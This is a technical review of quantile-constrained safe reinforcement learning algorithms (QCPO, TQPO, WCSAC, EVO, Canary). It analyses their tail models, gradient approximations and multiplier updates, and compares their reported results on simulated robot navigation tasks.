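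Learning $\alpha$ lets the Weibull curve fit tails that fall at different rates. Suppose the cost exceeds some level in 10% of episodes. Under a Weibull curve, the chance of exceeding twice that level is almost 4% if $\alpha=0.5$, 1% if $\alpha=1$ and 0.01% if $\alpha=2$. A Gaussian tail always has a squared term in its exponent, as with $\alpha=2$, so it can't represent costs whose probabilities fall more slowly. Jung and colleagues criticize WCSAC's Gaussian assumption for this reason.

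The $u$-quantile of a Weibull distribution is $\beta c_u^{1/\alpha}$, where $c_u=-\ln(1-u)$. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, with $\log\beta$ as the intercept and $1/\alpha$ as the slope. QCPO fits the line to its eight highest quantiles, at levels 0.70 to 0.98, by minimising

$$\frac18\sum_{i=18}^{25}\tfrac12\Big(\log\beta(s)+\frac{\log c_{u_i}}{\alpha(s)}-\log q_{u_i}(s)\Big)^2.$$

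The two-action example, an equal mixture of exponential costs with means 5 and 10, shows how well this can work. Fitting the line to the eight exact quantiles gives $\alpha=0.89$ and $\beta=6.94$. The table compares the fitted distribution with a Gaussian that has the correct mean and variance.

| Quantile level | Exact | Weibull fit | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 18.1 |
| 0.98 | 32.6 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
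| 0.999 | 62.2 | 61.3 | 33.1 |

The Gaussian is adequate at 0.90 and poor above it. The Weibull density at the 0.9-quantile is also within 2% of the true value. But a mixture of exponentials is easy to fit with a Weibull curve, since the exponential is a Weibull distribution with $\alpha=1$.

Contact costs can be harder to fit. If the robot has more than a 70% chance of making no further contact, the true 0.70-quantile is zero. The network's outputs are always positive, but as one approaches zero, its logarithm becomes a very large negative number. That single point can dominate the fit and distort the curve at the higher quantile levels that matter.

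### Replacing the density ratio with a clipped weight

With a density available, QCPO can score each action by how much it contributes to the cost quantile. In theory the score is $\mu\{c+\gamma q_u(s')-q_u(s)\}$, where $u=1-\varepsilon_0$. Jung and colleagues found that the estimated ratio $\mu$ varied too much in practice, so they replaced it with

$$w=1+\mathrm{clip}(\log\mu,\,-0.5,\,0.5).$$

The clip function limits values to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so every weight lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Clipping takes effect when the ratio is below about 0.61 or above about 1.65. The formula is based on the approximation $\log\mu \approx \mu-1$, which is close when $\mu$ is near 1.

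The lower limit reduces noise and also keeps the weight positive, so the weight can change the size of an action's score but never its sign. Without the limit, the weight $1+\log\mu$ would be negative for any ratio below 0.37, and the algorithm would encourage actions that raise the quantile. The theorems don't cover this substitution, and the new weights no longer average 1. In the two-action example, the weights 0.51 and 1.49 become 0.50 and 1.40.

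The denominator of the ratio also differs between the theory and the implementation. In the theory, it contains the density of the cost from the current state, but the appendix formulas for the implementation use the next state's Weibull parameters in both the numerator and the denominator. This may be a typing error, but it matters to anyone reimplementing the algorithm from the paper. If a step incurs no cost, the target $z'=q_u(s)/\gamma$ is only 1% above the current quantile. The printed formula is then a ratio of the same density at two nearby points, so the weight is usually close to 1 whatever action the agent takes. Most steps incur no cost, so the correction would nearly disappear from most of the training data.

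In the two-action example, which has no immediate cost or discounting, the printed formula gives both actions a weight of 1. The table shows how fast the quantile appears to rise with the probability of B under each version of the advantage.

| Calculation | Slope |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 12.36 |
| Theoretical weights | 11.12 |
| Weights after taking the logarithm and clipping | 10.57 |
| All weights equal to 1 | 11.51 |

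Omitting the weights gives the closest approximation here. This example shows that the weights don't always improve the gradient, even when the densities are known exactly, but one example can't show that they are useless. Training QCPO with all weights set to 1 would test how much they contribute.

### The policy update

QCPO combines the scores for reward and cost into

$$\hat A=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)-\lambda\,w\{c+\gamma q_u(s')-q_u(s)\}.$$

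PPO then raises the probability of actions with a positive score and lowers that of actions with a negative one. Let $\rho$ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy. The loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,0.9,1.1)\hat A\}\big].$$

Raising the probability of an action with a positive score more than 10% above its previous value doesn't reduce the loss any further. The same is true of lowering the probability of an action with a negative score more than 10% below its previous value. This limit replaces the penalty on KL divergence in the policy improvement theorem. It discourages large changes but doesn't strictly prevent them, because updates for other states and actions can still push a probability past the limit.

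Stooke and colleagues also divide their combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so that a large multiplier doesn't produce a destabilising update. The QCPO formulas don't include this division. This may matter little, because QCPO uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients.

### The multiplier as a feedback loop

The threshold $d$ doesn't appear in the policy loss. It enters only through the update of the Lagrange multiplier:

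$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{\lambda+0.1\,(\hat q-d),\,0\}.$$

Here $\hat q$ is the $(1-\varepsilon_0)$-quantile of the total costs in 100 episodes. Jung and colleagues use this measured quantile instead of the network's estimate, so errors in that estimate don't directly affect the multiplier.

Stooke and colleagues point out that this kind of update is integral control, a standard engineering technique in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. For example, a thermostat might slowly increase the heating for as long as a room is too cold. Similarly, $\lambda$ keeps rising while the measured quantile is above 15, and it can settle at a positive value only when the quantile averages 15. QCPO can therefore hold the outage probability near its target even with an inaccurate gradient, provided that a larger $\lambda$ still makes the policy safer.

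Some gradient errors are harmless for the same reason. If the algorithm overstates every action's effect on the quantile by a factor of two, $\lambda$ can settle at half the value and produce the same policy. Errors that differ between actions are more damaging. The agent may then give up a lot of reward to avoid a minor risk while accepting a larger risk that it could have avoided with little loss of reward. It still satisfies the constraint but earns less than it could.

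Li and colleagues suggest that the biased approximation may make QCPO too conservative. The feedback loop should correct this if it persists, since $\lambda$ falls whenever the measured quantile is below $d$, but the correction can be slow. Costs can't be negative, so one update can lower $\lambda$ by at most 1.5 when $d=15$. A measured quantile of 75 early in training would raise $\lambda$ by 6, which would take at least four updates to undo.

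Integral control can also oscillate. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow recovery from overshoot in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried with a limit on expected cost. Updating the multiplier faster reduced the oscillations but eventually lowered the return. They got better results by adding terms that respond to the current violation and to rising costs. The published QCPO rule has only the integral term.

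QCPO needs 100 episodes to measure the quantile but collects only about 12 per round, and the resulting delay can make oscillation worse. Jung and colleagues don't specify whether they reuse recent episodes or wait for 100 new ones. Reusing episodes would base each update of the multiplier $\lambda$ on a mixture of policies from more than eight rounds, while waiting would allow only about 50 updates in a run of five million steps.

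The episode costs are probably undiscounted, unlike the learned quantiles. Jung and colleagues describe $\hat q$ as a quantile of the "sum of costs in a trajectory" without mentioning a discount factor, and Stooke and colleagues use undiscounted episode costs for their multiplier. A robot that touches an object on a steady 1.5% of its steps has an undiscounted cost of 15 over 1,000 steps, but a discounted cost of only about 1.5.

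If the feedback loop measures the undiscounted total cost of an episode, QCPO constrains that total, and the mismatch with the discounted cost affects the gradient instead. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 63% of the weight in a discounted cost falls on the next 100 steps, so the policy learns mainly to lower the upper quantile of cost over short stretches. Such a policy may not be the one that limits the 90th percentile of a whole episode's cost with the smallest loss of reward.

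### What 100 episodes can measure

A sample of 100 episodes gives only a rough estimate of the outage probability. If the true probability is 0.10, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/100}=0.03$, so measured values between 0.04 and 0.16 are within two standard errors. The quantile estimate is also noisy. For an exponential cost with a 0.9-quantile of 15, the estimate's standard error is about 2 units of cost, which shifts a multiplier update by about 0.2. Errors from separate samples partly cancel over time, but samples that share episodes also share much of their error.

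The problem is worse for rare outages. At a true probability of 0.02, a sample of 100 costs contains two violations on average, and about 13% of samples contain none. The measured quantile also tends to be too low. For exponential costs, the third-highest of 100 values, a common estimate of the 0.98-quantile, averages 3.69 times the mean cost, while the true quantile is 3.91 times the mean. A multiplier that holds the average measurement at $d$ would therefore allow an outage probability of about 0.025 instead of 0.02.

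For a target outage probability of 0.001, the measured quantile is the highest cost in the sample. If costs are exponentially distributed, holding the average of this maximum at $d$ would allow an outage probability of about 0.0056, more than five times the target. QCPO would need a much larger sample, or a reliable model of the tail, to control outages this rare.

Verifying such a low probability after training also takes many episodes. If the true outage probability were 0.001, the chance of no violations in $n$ independent episodes would be $0.999^n$, which falls below 5% at $n=2{,}995$. An engineer would therefore need about 3,000 episodes in a row without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.001. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is three million steps with a fixed policy, or 60% as many as in a main training run.

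## How QCPO performed against other safe reinforcement learning methods

Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on four simulated tasks in which a robot moves around a flat arena. The robot earns reward for getting closer to a goal and a bonus of 1 for reaching it, after which a new goal appears. The costs are the 0/1 contact costs described earlier. (The reward formula in their appendix has its two distances the wrong way round, and would reward the robot for moving away.)

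In SimpleButtonEnv, the robot travels back and forth between two buttons and has to avoid three hazards, all in fixed positions. DynamicEnv also has three hazards, but their positions and each new goal's position are random. GremlinEnv has five hazards and three objects that move in circles. In DynamicButtonEnv, one of six buttons is the goal and the other five count as hazards.

Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the threshold $d$ was 15, and the target outage probabilities were 0.1 and 0.2. Jung and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds. PPO-Lagrangian, which limits expected cost, kept the mean cost near 15 but exceeded the threshold in about 35% of episodes on SimpleButtonEnv and DynamicEnv and about 30% on the other two tasks. These rates are fairly close to the 37% calculated earlier for exponential costs.

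QCPO stayed close to both targets on all four tasks. This is mainly evidence that its feedback loop works, since the multiplier responds to measured episode costs. The quality of the gradient should be more visible in the return, but the 2022 experiments are less informative about that. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return on every task except DynamicButtonEnv, but it achieved this by touching more objects.

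Jung and colleagues also tried target outage probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02 on SimpleButtonEnv and DynamicEnv. QCPO met both targets but needed more training, and these runs lasted 20 million steps instead of five million. The reported outage probabilities come from the latest 100 episodes, so one extra violation changes the measurement by 0.01, which is half of the 0.02 target.

### Why the comparison with WCSAC is hard to interpret

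The other baseline was Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021 and which limits CVaR under a Gaussian assumption. Its network estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the future cost. For a 10% tail, the CVaR of a Gaussian is $\mu+1.755\,\sigma$.

WCSAC met the outage targets on SimpleButtonEnv but exceeded them on the other three tasks, even though a CVaR limit is stricter than the outage constraint. On SimpleButtonEnv, where both methods met the targets, QCPO earned more reward. Jung and colleagues attribute this to QCPO using more of the permitted outage probability.

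That explanation is plausible, but the two methods differ in several ways. WCSAC has a different constraint and a different tail model. It also builds on Soft Actor-Critic, which reuses old experience, whereas QCPO builds on PPO, which discards it. Jung and colleagues consider Soft Actor-Critic the better algorithm on most unconstrained tasks, which makes QCPO's advantage on SimpleButtonEnv more impressive. WCSAC uses its network's estimate of CVaR to check whether it meets the constraint. Unlike QCPO, it doesn't use measured episode costs to correct errors in that estimate.

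Jung and colleagues also tested WCSAC on DynamicEnv with a Weibull distribution in place of the Gaussian, keeping the CVaR constraint and the base algorithm. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the tail model. The modified version met both outage targets, while the original did not, which supports their criticism of the Gaussian tail.

However, the tail shape alone may not explain the violations. If costs were exponential and the network learned their mean and standard deviation exactly, both would equal $m$, and the Gaussian formula would give a CVaR of $2.755\,m$ instead of the true $3.303\,m$. With $d=15$, WCSAC would then allow a mean of up to 5.44, where the outage probability is 6.4%. This is still below the 10% target because limiting CVaR is stricter than limiting the outage probability. Violations at that target therefore suggest that the learned mean or variance was also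 wrong, or that the cost distribution was very different from an exponential.

Yang and colleagues later dropped the Gaussian assumption. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) describes a 2023 version of the method that limits CVaR using an implicit quantile network, which takes a quantile level as input and outputs the matching quantile. This version therefore doesn't assume that the distribution has a fixed shape. It would be a fairer comparison for QCPO than the 2021 version.

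### TQPO's sampled gradient

Li and colleagues tested QCPO most directly, comparing it with their own algorithm, Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO), which enforces the same quantile constraint. Unlike QCPO, TQPO uses no additional cost, Weibull curve or density ratio. It keeps a running estimate $q$ of the cost quantile and moves it part of the way towards the quantile of each new batch. It then updates the policy with PPO, using a score that combines the reward advantage with a penalty based on whether the sampled cost exceeds $q$.

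The penalty follows from the exact quantile gradient. Let $C$ be the cumulative cost and let $S=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. The probability of staying at or below a fixed $q$ is $F(q)=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf 1\{C\le q\}]$, so

$$-\nabla_\theta F(q)=-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf 1\{C\le q\}\,S]=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf 1\{C>q\}\,S].$$

The second equality holds because $S$ averages to zero. Like QPO, TQPO omits the division by the density. The policy should therefore lose $\lambda$ when the cost is above $q$:

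$$\hat A=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)-\lambda\,\mathbf 1\{C>q\}.$$

The published formula instead subtracts $\lambda\,\mathbf 1\{C\le q\}$, which penalises the low-cost samples. The mistake starts where Li and colleagues write $F(q)$ as the expected value of $\mathbf 1\{C\ge q\}$. Training with the printed sign would push costs up, which would raise $\lambda$ and push costs up further. TQPO ended close to its safety targets, so the experiments almost certainly used the correct sign.

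A second discrepancy is that the printed score compares $q$ with the cost remaining from the current state, not with the total cost of the episode. Suppose an episode has ten contacts in each half and $q$ is 15. At most ten contacts remain at any point in the second half, so the score does not penalize actions there, even though they took the total past 15. Estimating the gradient for whole-episode cost would require using the episode's total.

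### A multiplier that recovers faster

TQPO also changes how the multiplier moves. To avoid QCPO's slow recovery from early overshoot, Li and colleagues replace the fixed step size with two rates, one for increases and one for decreases:

$$\eta_+=\frac{p+\delta}{1+\delta},\qquad \eta_-=\frac{1-p+\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the measured quantile is at or below $d$, and $\delta$ is a small constant. Early in training, the quantile is almost always above $d$, so $p$ is near zero. With $\delta=0.1$, this gives a rate of 0.09 for increases and 1 for decreases. Once the quantile is below $d$ half the time, both rates are 0.55.

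Li and colleagues prove that TQPO converges to an optimal policy, but the proof relies on conditions that the implementation doesn't meet. It assumes that the objective is strictly concave in the policy's parameters, which is generally false for neural networks. It also requires the multiplier's step size to shrink towards zero, whereas the rates above never fall below 0.09 when $\delta=0.1$.

TQPO was compared with QCPO and PPO-Lagrangian on three of the same tasks, with SimpleButtonEnv renamed "SimpleEnv". The threshold was again 15, and each method was run with five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian's safety probability (the share of episodes at or below the threshold) was under 70%, in line with the 2022 results.

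| Task | Safety target | QCPO return | QCPO safety | TQPO return | TQPO safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv | 90% | 8.6 | 92% | 16.1 | 89% |
| SimpleEnv | 95% | 2.1 | 97% | 14.2 | 95% |
| DynamicEnv | 90% | 10.0 | 91% | 14.4 | 90% |
| DynamicEnv | 95% | 3.5 | 97% | 12.5 | 94% |
| GremlinEnv | 90% | 0.33 | 92% | 0.77 | 90% |
| GremlinEnv | 95% | −1.43 | 94% | −0.66 | 93% |

TQPO had a higher return than QCPO in every setting. It fell slightly short of the safety target in three of the six settings, and QCPO did in one. QCPO's extra safety can't explain the gap in return on SimpleEnv or DynamicEnv, because TQPO trained for 95% safety was safer and had a higher return than QCPO trained for 90%. On GremlinEnv, neither method learned much at the 95% target. A negative return there means the robot lost more ground than it gained, even after counting any bonuses.

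TQPO was also slightly quicker to train, taking about 10% less time on average.

The short training runs may have favoured TQPO. The learning curves cover about 400 epochs, which is just under five million steps if an epoch matches QCPO's round of 12,000 steps. Jung and colleagues trained QCPO for 20 million steps at the same 95% safety level. The comparison may therefore show that TQPO learns faster, but it doesn't settle which method would earn more reward after longer training.

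### Separating the gradient from the multiplier

Li and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps parts of a method to find out what each contributes. All versions had a safety target of 95%.

| Version | SimpleEnv return | SimpleEnv safety | DynamicEnv return | DynamicEnv safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCPO | 2.1 | 97% | 3.5 | 97% |
| QCPO with the new multiplier update | 4.7 | 95% | 8.0 | 95% |
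| TQPO without the new multiplier update | 10.3 | 96% | 5.26 | 95% |
| TQPO with fixed rates of 0.2 and 0.8 | 13.9 | 92% | 11.9 | 92% |
| TQPO | 14.2 | 95% | 12.5 | 94% |

Both changes contribute to TQPO's advantage over QCPO. On SimpleEnv, where the advantage is 12.1, giving QCPO the new multiplier update adds 2.6, while switching to TQPO without that update adds 8.2. On DynamicEnv, where the advantage is 9.0, the multiplier update adds 4.5 and the switch adds 1.8. On both tasks, the two changes together add more than the sum of their separate effects.

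Slow recovery of the multiplier explains QCPO's excessive caution better than a biased approximation of the quantile, to which Li and colleagues attribute its 97% safety. In their ablation, QCPO reached 95% on both tasks when they changed only the multiplier update and kept the approximation.

The approximation may still reduce reward. With the new update, QCPO matched TQPO's safety on SimpleEnv but earned only a third as much reward. This casts some doubt on the expectation that QCRL's step-by-step signal would make learning more efficient. The result comes from a single comparison with five seeds, run by TQPO's developers, and the two programs may differ in other ways. It is still the best evidence available, and it favours sampling over the approximation.

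The fixed-rate version shows how an asymmetric update can distort the constraint. For the same distance from $d$, $\lambda$ rises a quarter as fast as it falls, so it can settle only if the measured quantile's total excess above $d$ is four times its total shortfall below $d$. The quantile therefore stays too high on average, which fits the drop in safety to 92%. TQPO's adaptive rates mostly avoid this because they become equal once the quantile is above and below $d$ equally often.

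### EVO and the generalized Pareto tail

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, chose a different curve for the tail. Their algorithm, EVO, uses a result from extreme value theory: for many distributions, the amount by which a sample exceeds a high cutoff approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution. If $z$ is that excess, the chance of a larger one is

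$$\Pr(Z>z)=\Big(1+\frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. A positive $\xi$ gives a tail that falls more slowly than any Weibull tail, while the limit $\xi\to0$ gives an exponential tail.

EVO fits the curve to the costs above the mean, takes a chosen quantile of the excess and requires the mean plus this quantile to be at most $d$. For an exponential cost with mean $m$, about 37% of costs exceed the mean, and the 0.9-quantile of the whole distribution is $2.303\,m$, which is the mean plus an excess of $1.303\,m$. With an exact fit and a matching quantile level, EVO therefore imposes the same constraint as QCPO.

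EVO updates its policy quite differently. It extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that limits expected cost and keeps each policy change small. In the update as printed, only the mean cost depends on the new policy, and the tail term is a constant taken from the latest fit. EVO in effect tightens the limit on mean cost when the tail is long, but it doesn't score actions by how they affect the tail. In the two-path driving example, its cost gradient would still favour the path with the lower mean cost and the more dangerous tail.

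To get more tail data for its fit, EVO reuses old samples and multiplies each cost by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. This gives the right mean but the wrong distribution. For example, if an action has become twice as likely, EVO turns its cost of 10 into a cost of 20, which never occurred. Keeping the cost at 10 and giving it twice the weight would preserve the tail.

Gao and colleagues cite QCPO but did not include it in their tests of EVO. They ran EVO on eight robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25, six seeds and ten million training steps, and compared it mainly with CPO, WCSAC, Saute and Simmer. The last two add information about the remaining cost budget to the state.

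The summary measure divides the average return by the share of violating episodes plus a small constant, then normalises the result. EVO had the highest score on seven of the eight tasks. On a navigation task with a car, it scored 0.267, against 0.163 for WCSAC and 0.169 for CPO. On four of the tasks, however, its lead over the next method was 0.008 or less. Because the score combines reward and safety, readers can't work out the outage probability from it. The reported lack of violations during training applies to average cost, not to individual episodes.

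### Canary and Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess avoid modelling the tail altogether. Their algorithm, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation above the mean for any distribution with a finite variance:

$$\Pr(C-\mu\ge k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

To guarantee an outage probability of at most $\varepsilon_0$, Canary requires

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon_0}-1}\le d.$$

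With $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, the Cantelli constraint requires the mean plus three standard deviations to be at most $d$. For exponential costs with mean $m$ and $d=15$, this gives $4m\le15$, so the largest permitted mean is 3.75, and the outage probability at that mean is 1.8%. The CVaR limit permits a mean of up to 4.54, and the quantile limit up to 6.51. Tangri and Calliess point out that any policy that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets the CVaR constraint.

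In return for this strictness, Canary needs only the mean and variance, which it can express exactly as sums over steps. If $y_t$ is the cost so far, then

$$C^2=\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\gamma^t c_t^2+2y_tc_t\big).$$

For example, two undiscounted contacts contribute 1 and then $1+2=3$, which add up to $2^2$. Canary adds the accumulated cost and the current discount to the state, so ordinary advantage estimates also apply to the squared cost.

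Canary's estimates of the mean and variance also use more of the data, because every episode with a non-zero cost contributes, not only the rare ones that exceed the threshold. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative noise in these estimates stays bounded as the target gets smaller, provided that non-zero costs remain common.

Canary was tested at a target of 0.02 with 30 seeds in three environments. EcoAnt is a walking robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. Their thresholds were 150, 100 and 5.5, respectively. The comparison included CPO with a violation indicator as its cost and CVaR-CPO, which limits CVaR using a learned cost distribution. The table gives averages over the second half of training.

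| Task | Method | Outage probability | Seeds within target | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.002 | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 0.038 | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 0.030 | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 0.011 | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 0.015 | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 0.060 | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 0.016 | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 0.020 | 53% | 0.93 |
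| IcyLake | CPO | 0.041 | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest outage probability on every task, though CVaR-CPO was equally reliable on PointGoal. CPPO, a PPO method with a CVaR limit, kept at most 47% of seeds within the target on any task. Canary's safety came with lower reward. On EcoAnt, its outage probability was a tenth of the target, while CPO earned two and a half times as much reward and exceeded the target by only one percentage point.

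Canary did not satisfy its own constraint on EcoAnt or PointGoal. For an outage target of 0.02, the constraint requires the threshold to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean, but the median was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. Most seeds still met the outage target because Cantelli's inequality allows for much worse distributions than the ones that occurred.

In the same measurements, a Gaussian greatly underestimates outage probabilities far into the tail. It predicts roughly one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal, but the observed rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, respectively. WCSAC's targets of 0.1 and 0.2 lie much closer to the centre of the distribution, where the Gaussian error is smaller.

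Tangri and Calliess left WCSAC out of their experiments because it reuses old experience, and they neither tested nor cited QCPO. QCPO is designed to use the full outage allowance, which Canary does not, but QCPO's multiplier is noisy at a target as low as 0.02. Running QCPO and Canary on the same tasks would show whether the extra reward is worth the noisier control.
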